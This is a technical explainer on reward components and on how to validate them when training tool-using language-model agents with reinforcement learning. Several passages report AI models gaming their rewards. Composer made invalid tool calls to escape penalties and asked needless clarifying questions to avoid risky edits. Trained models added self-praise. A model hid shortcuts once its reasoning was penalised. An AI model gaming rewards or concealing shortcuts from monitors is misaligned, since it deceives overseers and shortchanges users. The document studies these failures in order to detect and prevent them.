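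Agents have learned to game component rewards. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for moving toward the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in tiny circles.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is always safe in this respect. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the agent is to finishing. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it earns

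extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a potential-based shaping reward to the original reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the developer assigns to states. The agent earns a reward for moving to a more promising state but loses it if it returns, so it gains nothing by going in circles.

For the flight change, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent knows the booking, 0.5 once it also knows the fare rules, and 0 when the run ends for any reason. With γ = 1, the five runs earn these extra rewards:

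| Run | Extra reward for each call | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | +0.2, +0.3, −0.5 | 0 |
| B: no fare check | +0.2, −0.2 | 0 |
| C: repeated lookups | +0.2, six zeros, −0.2 | 0 |
| D: wrong date | +0.2, +0.3, −0.5 | 0 |
| E: recovered from an error | 0, +0.2, +0.3, −0.5 | 0 |

The sums are equal for a general reason. If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only the two ends:

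sum = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

All runs of a task start in the same state, so the extra rewards change every run's total by the same amount. Under GRPO the group's mean changes by that amount too, and the standard deviation stays the same. If R is a run's original reward, then

advantage = [(R − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))] / standard deviation = (R − mean) / standard deviation

The run would have had the same advantage without potential-based rewards, so these rewards have no effect when GRPO gives each run a single advantage, as in Qian and colleagues' version. The agent still learns nothing from a group in which every run fails.

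These rewards can help only if the training method assigns credit to individual calls. In run D, the fare check earns +0.3 and the wrong update earns −0.5. In run A, the correct update earns −0.5 plus 1 for the outcome, for a total of +0.5. A method that uses each call's own reward could distinguish these calls, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward gives both of D's calls the same −1.22. Proximal policy optimization, which Yu and colleagues used for StepTool, can use these differences. The benefit should be largest early in training, because the potentials add nothing once the algorithm's second model predicts future rewards accurately.

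Developers can also lose the guarantee by accident. If they don't reset the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, an agent that reads the fare rules and gives up keeps 0.5. The 0.5 is then ordinary partial credit, which does affect GRPO.

### What component rewards do instead

Component rewards for tool calls rarely have this form. ToolRL gives an agent points for correct argument names and doesn't subtract them later, however the task ends. StepTool still gives the points for a successful call when the agent repeats a lookup, and it doesn't subtract them later either.

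When GRPO computes one advantage per run, a component affects training only if its total differs between runs of the same task, and the theorem doesn't cover such components. Partial credit differs between runs by design, because developers add it to rank some failed runs above others.

Even without a guarantee, a component reward may be harmless, depending largely on which run earns the most. In ToolRL the correct call earns the full 4 points, so an agent that can make that call gains nothing by making a different one. A reward for calling `get_fare_rules` is less safe, because an agent that ignores the output earns just as much as one that uses it. A reward for long reasoning is even less safe, because the longest response may be wrong. An agent is also more likely to pursue an easy component when the task is hard, as Liu, Dong and colleagues found with length limits in mathematics.

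### A bonus for longer reasoning

Qian and colleagues tested a reward of this last kind. Models that reason well often write at length, so the researchers added a third component to ToolRL's format and correctness rewards:

length reward = min(length of reasoning / 512, 1)

They chose 512 because the untrained models rarely wrote even half that much. In a second version, the target doubled gradually during training. The table shows the effect on BFCL.

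| Model and measure | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B: overall | 46.2% | 33.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B: refrains when no tool fits | 56.4% | 4.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B: overall | 53.0% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B: refrains when no tool fits | 84.9% | 71.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B: overall | 44.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B: refrains when no tool fits | 62.2% | 63.8% | 57.8% |

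The reasoning did get longer, especially in the Qwen models. With the fixed target, the smallest model lost the ability to refrain from calling tools, but it could still write calls fairly well, and its accuracy on BFCL's basic call tests fell only from 78.0% to 70.6%.

The length reward adds at most 1 to a total that can already reach 4, but it can still do this much damage because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. If all four responses in a group are correct and have reasoning of length 100, 150, 200 and 250, their rewards differ only because of length, and by at most 0.3 points. Their advantages are still −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, which is as strong a push as a difference in correctness would give.

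It is less certain that the models were gaming the reward. They may have padded their reasoning with empty text, or they may have tried to solve the task and reasoned their way to an unsuitable tool. Qian and colleagues suspect overthinking. Each setting has only one score, and Llama improved slightly with the fixed target. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 56.4% to 4.5%, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarding one component can severely harm performance on another.

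### Planting a flaw in the reward

In ordinary training with an LLM judge, nobody knows the true quality of the responses, so it is hard to say when a rising score stops reflecting better work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a flaw they know about. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores a response against a rubric, and the other checks only whether the response has some irrelevant feature. The model trains on

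reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature

where the feature is 0 or 1. This has the same form as a decomposed reward with one badly chosen component. The rubric score on its own serves as the measure of true quality, although it also comes from a language model.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, without tools on general instructions and healthcare questions. For each kind of task, they rewarded four features in separate runs: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed structure. They dated the start of hacking to the first update at which the full reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. Because the date depends on what counts as "common", they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most frequent date.

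Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The two exceptions were the runs involving blessings in response to general instructions and a fixed structure in healthcare answers, which the researchers think the model rarely produced by chance.

| Rewarded feature | Tasks | Hacking began at update | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Healthcare | 68 | 1.02 | 75 | 43.2 |
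| Particular words | Healthcare | 91 | 0.91 | 86 | 44.4 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 | 132 | 27.3 |
| Fixed structure | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 | 383 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Healthcare | 460 | 0.57 | 454 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 | 482 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 updates, before any hacking. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses. On both kinds of task, hacking started later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training incidentally reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good work. Self-praise mostly accompanied poor work, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs.

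The self-praising models started hacking late but scored worst on both benchmarks, well below the untrained model's 42.8 on the healthcare benchmark and 31.7 on the instruction benchmark. The model trained with the rubric score alone as the reward reached 47.4 and 33.3. A developer who checked for hacking only during the first 400 updates would have missed the two worst cases.

Once hacking started, it usually spread fast. The fixed structure spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A smaller bonus didn't slow the structure's spread, which took about 140 updates to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

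The detector in the table is another language-model agent. It reads the training log, which contains the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric score or the planted feature. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at different points in training, and estimates when it began. In four of the six runs, the estimate fell inside the range given by the 12 threshold pairs, and in the other two it was within six updates of that range.

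Simpler detectors did worse. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running an Opus model, put the start of the structure hack at update 121 instead of 301. Monitors that looked at one update at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. A single self-praising response may look harmless, and the problem becomes obvious only across hundreds of them. All six runs contained hacking, though, so the comparison does not show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

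### Pressure on written reasoning

Training can also put pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from one such training run, reported in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

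If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned hacking would have seen a large improvement.

This was one small run and not part of any released model. But mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, so that pressure is the likely cause.

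An airline could get the same result by penalizing messages in which the agent admits to skipping the fare check. Run B's agent would then learn to skip the check and say nothing about it. A penalty for the missing `get_fare_rules` call is harder to escape, because the log records whether the agent made the call.

### Broken calls and clarifying questions

The most direct evidence about tool calls comes from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, and describes two ways the model exploited the reward.

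At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that it never received a negative reward. Although these calls earned no reward, they probably became more likely because training made the other failing responses less likely, and the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

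The airline task could have the same loophole. If the scoring program skipped any run it couldn't parse, an agent unsure of the date could avoid a penalty by garbling the update. ToolRL doesn't have this weakness, because a response with a garbled call gets a low reward and stays in the group.

The other exploit was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Suppose an edit earns 1 if it works and −1 if it fails, and a question earns 0. Asking then has the higher expected reward whenever the edit is less than 50% likely to work. Cursor couldn't simply penalize questions, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

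They don't report how common the broken calls were, and the claim that the model made them deliberately is their interpretation. They also argue that live training makes hacking easier to catch, because users who want something done will object when it isn't. That applies to a broken call or a needless question, but not to run B, whose customer gets the right flight and would have no reason to complain.

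### Gates, caps and held-out measures

One way developers try to prevent gaming is to gate component rewards, so that an agent can't earn them while failing at the task. Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer helped in Liu, Dong and colleagues' mathematics experiments. For tool calls, gated rewards did better in the comparisons in MATCH and ToolRLA, but those comparisons measured accuracy and errors, not whether the gates reduced gaming.

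A gate stops an agent from giving up the task to collect a component reward, but the component still counts in full among successful runs, because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If ToolRL's length reward had counted only for correct calls, the group of four correct responses would have had the same advantages, and the model would still have learned to write more.

Another answer is to cap the reward from each component. Rewarding only the first `get_booking` call would cut run C's reward from 1.6 to 0.2 and remove any incentive to repeat the call. But limits did not prevent the harm from Qian and colleagues' length reward, which was capped at 1, or from Wang and colleagues' planted bonus, which had a fixed size. Caps work against repetition, but they are much weaker against a component that the agent can easily satisfy once in every run.

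Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, cap the average across many responses instead. They start with a language model that has already trained on human preferences and reconstruct the reward it seems to be pursuing, by comparing its responses with those of the model before training. They then split this reward into many small features and look for those that contribute unusually much to known examples of hacking. With the reward divided into a clean part and a hacked part, they retrain the model in one of several ways:

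- reward only the clean part
- subtract the hacked part as a penalty
- keep the average of the hacked part below a ceiling, typically 10% to 20% of its original level

The penalty grows automatically when the average exceeds the ceiling and shrinks when it doesn't. Beigi and colleagues report that their methods, including a simpler one without reinforcement learning, significantly reduced hacking and kept the model's other abilities within 3% of the original. They tested the methods on wordy answers, needless refusals and an artificial reward, but not on tool-using agents. The approach also needs examples of the hacking, so it can only repair faults that are already known.

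Held-out measures, which developers track but never reward, have the best record of revealing when agents game their rewards. BFCL's test of whether a model refrains from calling tools exposed the damage from ToolRL's length reward, and Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling. These measures give developers a chance to change a reward before they release the agent, though they don't stop the agent from gaming it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find the component responsible. Developers may already be getting better at this. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, although a lower rate alone doesn't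 show which change in training produced it.

A held-out measure can share the weakness of the reward. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses. The model that had learned to praise itself on general instructions scored 10.5, while the one trained without the planted bonus scored 8.5, even though the self-praising model was almost ten points behind on the instruction benchmark. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits that the flawed reward had encouraged.

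## How a decomposition is validated

A component score may not measure what its name suggests. A score called "efficiency" may mostly measure how soon the agent gives up, and a score called "argument accuracy" may fall because the agent wrote a correct date in an unusual format. The formula gives a plausible number either way, so developers have to test what the score measures. They can compare it with labels, insert faults into good runs to see whether it changes, or check whether it predicts other outcomes. Each test can miss problems that another would reveal.

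### Agreement with labels

The most direct test is to compare a score with cases where the right answer is known. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, did this for TRACE, a method for scoring runs without a reference path. A program stores every tool call and its output in an "evidence bank". An LLM judge then uses the bank to compute three scores:

- efficiency: the share of stored calls that the final answer needed
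- hallucination: the share of the agent's written thoughts that earlier tool outputs don't support
- adaptivity: the share of tool failures after which the agent acknowledges the problem and tries a sensible alternative

The test of these scores started with correct solutions from GTA, a benchmark of tasks with images. GPT-4o inserted wasted calls, unsupported thoughts and responses to failed tools into these solutions, which produced 761 labeled runs. The table shows how often each model matched the labels, first as a plain judge that read the whole run and then with TRACE.

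| Judge | Efficiency | Hallucination | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% → 94.6% | 89.7% → 95.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% → 94.2% | 94.4% → 95.4% | 98.0% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.7% → 70.5% | 89.6% → 93.8% | 79.0% → 85.3% |

The evidence bank helped the judges most in assessing efficiency. But on a second set of 735 runs, it changed the four stronger judges' accuracy on efficiency by less than two points, so the benefit depends on the data.

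Kim and colleagues also checked that the efficiency score does not depend on the order of calls when several orders are valid. They scored every valid order for a set of such tasks. With Claude as the judge, the scores averaged 98.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 1.3. An older method that checks whether each step is consistent with the previous ones averaged 77.3, with a standard deviation of 10.0. This is a good test for any component that might penalize valid alternatives.

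The labels have limits. Three language models had to approve every run in the test set, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, later also served as a judge. Dropping disputed runs left the clearest cases, so the judges are probably less accurate on ordinary runs. Even if a judge agrees with the labels, the definition behind them could be wrong. In run A, for example, the agent could have announced the new booking without reading the fare rules, so a judge looking for the evidence behind the final answer might call the fare check wasteful.

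Other benchmarks test judges that score single steps. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 pairs of tool-use steps, one correct and one plausible but wrong, and measures how often a judge picks the correct one. GPT-5 averaged 74.4% over four sources of tasks. On the pairs from BFCL, though, GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 45.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. These scores are strange because both models had voted on which pairs to keep. A person agreed with 96% of a sample of the model-checked labels, so widespread errors are unlikely unless they are concentrated in BFCL. A small judge trained partly on BFCL pairs reached 86.4% on that source, but it may have learned patterns in the labels as well as how to use tools.

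*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used human labels instead. Experts marked 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. A step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as incorrect until the agent fixed the mistake. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6% of the labels on average. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs.

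A component computed from step labels can be misleading even when every label is correct. In this study, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate of the agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to quit before it could make more mistakes.

### Planting one fault at a time

Developers can create their own labels by taking a correct run, inserting one fault and scoring it again. The right component should fall and the others should stay where they were. For run A, the expected changes look like this:

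| Edit to run A | Required steps | Argument accuracy | Repeated calls | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fare check, as in B | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Add five identical lookups, as in C | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Change the date in the update, as in D | Same | Falls | Same | Wrong |
| Reword the closing message | Same | Same | Same | Same |

The second edit lets the agent finish after its repeated lookups. If the agent used up its budget as in run C, several components would change at once, and the test would be of little use for checking any one of them. The last edit is harmless, so it should change nothing. Without a cap, Liu's efficiency formula would fail the first row because it gives a higher score when the call is missing.

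*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) ran a test of this kind on a simulated support desk. To handle a refund request correctly, a fixed script verifies the customer, finds the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or escalates, and then replies. To introduce a fault, a program makes one edit to a correct run and replays the calls so that the tool outputs match the edit. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults. The faults include a refund without the eligibility check (like run B), a refund of the wrong amount (like D) and an early stop (like a version of C in which the agent gives up).

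Counting how many faults a judge catches can be very misleading. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with each of four faults. But those faults don't change the reply, so the judge had no way to detect them. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

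paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

For these four faults the result was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 clean ones, so its paired discrimination was 1. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of all faults, but it flagged 397 of the 400 runs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) applies the same subtraction to 637 pairs covering 13 families of faults, including fabricated claims and environment failures.

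The step-checking judge was much worse at classifying faults than at detecting them. It detected 257 of the 300 faults but gave 74 of those the wrong type. It flagged all 50 runs with an invented argument but labeled 35 of them as wrong tool choices. It detected most of the early stops but classified only 14 of the 50 correctly. A developer who turned these verdicts into component scores would see the tool-choice score fall when the real problem was an argument, so the decomposition would fail even though the judge detects bad runs well.

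A score can also fall in response to a real error, but by far too little. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) planted seven kinds of error in medical reasoning. Inserting irrelevant steps or replacing steps with ones from another case lowered the overall quality score by 27% to 51%. Multiplying numbers by a factor between 2 and 10, or deleting key steps, lowered it by only 4% to 7%. The score probably gives too little weight to numerical errors, since a tenfold overdose could seriously harm a patient.

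Planted faults tend to be more clear-cut than real ones. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 requests, and a rule checker found faults in 13 runs, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In the runs it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and written a reply that sounded like a resolution. The fault program never produced runs like these. Testing on planted faults can help screen out judges that are unlikely to be useful, but judges that pass still need to be tested on real runs.

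### Predicting success

If a component measures something important, it should help predict which runs succeed. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) tested this on τ-bench by dividing tool calls into ones that change the state, such as canceling a booking, and ones that only look something up. For each kind, it counted how many more or fewer calls the agent made than a successful reference run. It then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how each extra or missing call changes the odds of success.

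| Agent and domain | Cut in odds per state-changing call | Cut in odds per other call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 96% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 92% | 9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-5, airline | 87% | 4% |
| GPT-5, retail | 65% | 1% |

(The abstract gives the 92% and 96% figures the other way round.) Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% chance of success means odds of 1.5. Cutting those odds by 96% lowers them to 0.06, or a chance of about 6%, while cutting them by 19% leaves a chance of about 55%.

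The contrast is large, but much of it arises because τ-bench scores runs by comparing the final database with a target. An extra or missing change will usually break the match, while an extra lookup can't. The regression also uses only the number of calls, not their contents, so run D has no deviation despite its wrong date, and run B differs from run A by one apparently unimportant lookup.

A fairer test would be to predict an outcome that the benchmark doesn't compute from the same database. The airline could record how often each agent skips the fare check on ordinary tasks, then see whether that predicts failures on new tasks where the fare forbids a change. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on judges of single steps, having each judge choose among eight candidates as an agent worked. Judges that were more accurate on the paper's benchmark improved the agent more, and those below 50%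 accuracy often made it worse.

An intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard that asks the simulated customer to confirm each state-changing call, reminds the agent of the rules, and trims old parts of the conversation. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, it raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. This supports the idea that state-changing calls deserve extra attention. But they didn't test asking the customer to confirm an equal number of lookups instead, so some of the gain may come from asking the customer more questions of any kind.

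### Whether the components are redundant

Ten component scores may measure only two or three different things. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argue that following a recommended process and getting the right answer are different qualities. They used checklists to score how well three agents followed the process on 20 research tasks. On the 15 tasks from GAIA, GPT-4.1-mini scored higher than o3-mini on process (70% vs. 44%) but answered fewer questions correctly (33% vs. 40%).

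That reversal is a difference of one question, since 33% of 15 is five and 40% is six. Three models are also far too few to measure how two scores vary together. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated scores will produce the same ranking one time in six and exactly opposite rankings one time in six. A correlation between three pairs of numbers has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

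Gritta and colleagues have better evidence from a single task, on which GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for process but got the answer wrong, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. Comparing scores run by run gives a developer many more data points than comparing model averages. An intervention that changes one score but not another is also informative. In Rezaeian and colleagues' work, checking plans doubled the share of fully executable runs without changing the success rate.

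Correlations become useful with more agents. Princeton's page on the corrected airline benchmark lists scores for 13 agents. Across them, the success rate has a correlation of 0.96 with a score called predictability (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.99), but only 0.32 with consistency (−0.28 to 0.74). Predictability therefore adds little information about these agents beyond the success rate, while 13 agents are too few to determine the correlation with consistency precisely.

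The first correlation seems to come from the formula. The predictability score equals the page's Brier score for every agent. A Brier score normally measures the squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result, but here higher values are better. If an agent always says it is certain, such a score equals its success rate. The page also reports whether agents are more confident in the runs that succeed, and this measure's correlation with the success rate is only 0.56. For a developer who wants to know whether an agent recognizes its own failures, this measure is more useful than the predictability score.

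High correlation doesn't always justify dropping a component. The fare-check score and task success may agree on every ordinary task and differ only when a fare forbids the change, which is when the airline most needs the fare-check score.

### What an ablation changes

Researchers often test a reward component by ablation, which means removing it and training again. Under GRPO, this also changes how strongly the remaining components affect training. For the five runs with Liu's format, correctness and efficiency scores and no rule penalty, the table shows the advantages before and after removing efficiency.

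| Run | All three scores | Efficiency removed | Efficiency removed, original standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all correct | +0.85 | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| B: no fare check | +0.29 | −0.38 | −0.16 |
| C: repeated lookups | −1.96 | −1.72 | −0.72 |
| D: wrong date | +0.52 | +0.16 | +0.07 |
| E: recovered from an error | +0.29 | +0.97 | +0.40 |

Removing the efficiency reward lowers the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.59 to 0.25. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so each difference in correctness has 2.4 times as much influence. If the retrained agent gets worse, the cause could be the missing information about efficiency or the heavier weight on correctness. The ablations of ToolRLA and ToolRL don't separate these two causes.

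Multiplying the remaining reward by a constant won't help, because GRPO cancels the constant. A developer can instead keep dividing by the standard deviation of the full reward, as in the last column. Correctness then has the same influence as before, though the updates are smaller overall. Another control is to shuffle the efficiency scores among the runs of each group. This roughly preserves their spread and removes their connection to the agent's behavior, but it adds noise. If removing a component hurts under both controls, in several training runs of each, the component was probably contributing useful information.

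Researchers can also test a component by replacing it instead of deleting it. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide how many tools to show an agent. If the right tool is among the K tools chosen from N, the reward is log₂(N/K), which is higher for shorter lists. They replaced this reward with 2/(K + 1), which also favors short lists. On ToolBench, the program trained with the original reward found the right tool 61.9% of the time and showed 4.4 tools on average. With the replacement, it found the right tool 47.6% of the time and showed 1.5 tools on average.

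The swap shows that penalties for long lists don't all work equally well, but the replacement is also steeper. With 50 candidates, going from one tool to five cuts the original reward by 41% and the replacement by 67%. A gentler replacement might have performed much closer to the original.

### How much could be luck

Component scores often depend on fewer cases than the success rate, because many components apply only when a specific event occurs. Kim and colleagues could score adaptivity only after an agent had tried an unavailable tool. Claude Sonnet 4's published scores are consistent with a total of 22 such cases. With Claude as the judge, its score of 91% would mean that it adapted in 20 of them.

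For a score of p on n cases, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For Claude's 20 of 22 cases, the interval runs from 72% to 97%. GPT-4.1's score of 77% from the same judge lies inside it, so we can't conclude from these data that Claude adapts better than GPT-4.1. There is stronger evidence that Claude adapts better than o3-mini, which adapted in 13 of 22 cases. By an exact test, a difference at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two agents were equally adaptable.

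A confidence interval for a single judge's score accounts for the random choice of cases but not for the choice of judge. When four judges scored Claude's runs, their totals ranged from 17 to 21 out of 22, a difference of 18 percentage points.

An observed error rate of zero still needs a confidence interval. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an airline's real runs were faulty, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong.

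A developer needs roughly 250 cases to get a margin of about 5 points on a score near 80%. Repeated attempts at the same task narrow that margin less than the same number of different tasks would, because some tasks are harder than others. Developers usually account for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their runs, when they estimate the confidence interval.

### What guessing would score

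A judge's accuracy means little unless it is compared with what an uninformed judge would score. The step counts published in *AgentProcessBench* imply that about 77% of the steps in its BFCL runs were correct, so a judge that labeled every step correct would score about 77% on those runs. Only 3 of the 20 judges scored higher, and GPT-5.2 scored 71.6%.

TRACE's test set has a similar problem, because most steps in it are sound. Only 171 of the 761 runs contain planted waste. If each of those had one wasted step out of five, a judge that never flagged waste would score about 95.5% for efficiency, slightly above the best result with TRACE. With two, it would score 91%. A high adaptivity score may be even easier to get. Kim and colleagues describe planting only sensible responses to failed tools, and if the set contains no bad ones, a judge that always answered "adaptive" would be right every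 time.

A common correction rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 81.8% on the BFCL steps, but the baseline was 76.7%, so its corrected score is only 0.22. Cohen's kappa applies the same formula to agreement between two people, using the agreement expected by chance as the baseline. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps with a kappa of 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. They therefore disagreed about a quarter as often as they would have by chance.

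For lists of tools, Repantis and colleagues measure how many times better than chance the selection is, in bits:

bits over random = log₂(observed success / chance success)

On ToolBench, showing 5 of 50 tools included the right one 64.7% of the time, compared with 10% for 5 tools chosen at random. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these rates gives a score of 2.7 bits. Showing 20 tools raised the success rate to 77.3%, but it also raised the chance rate to 40%, so the score fell below 1 bit. This score shouldn't be the only guide, because showing one tool scores 4.5 bits even though it misses the right tool more than half the time.

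### A procedure for one component

A developer could validate a score for fare checks, or any similar component, as follows.

1. Write down what should lower the score, what should raise it and which changes should have no effect.
2. Draw 200 runs at random from several agents. Have two people label them without seeing the score, and calculate kappa. If the two people often disagree, fix the definition before testing the program.
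3. Compare the score with the agreed labels and with the best constant answer, such as "the agent always checked". With 200 runs, agreement of 90% has a margin of about 4 points. If the fault is rare, also read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, as Thaman did.
4. Take 50 correct runs, plant each fault separately, and add a harmless edit as a control. Record the change in every component, and subtract the flag rate on the clean originals. Catching all 50 faults would still be compatible with a true rate of 93%.
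5. Calculate correlations with the success rate and the other components across runs. Investigate any that are close to 1, starting with the formulas.
6. Collect new tasks in which the behavior should matter, such as fares that forbid a change, and check whether the score from ordinary tasks predicts the results.
7. Before using the component as a reward, train with it, without it and with its values shuffled, at least three times each. Then repeat the second and third steps on runs from the trained agent, which may have found ways to earn the score that no earlier agent used.
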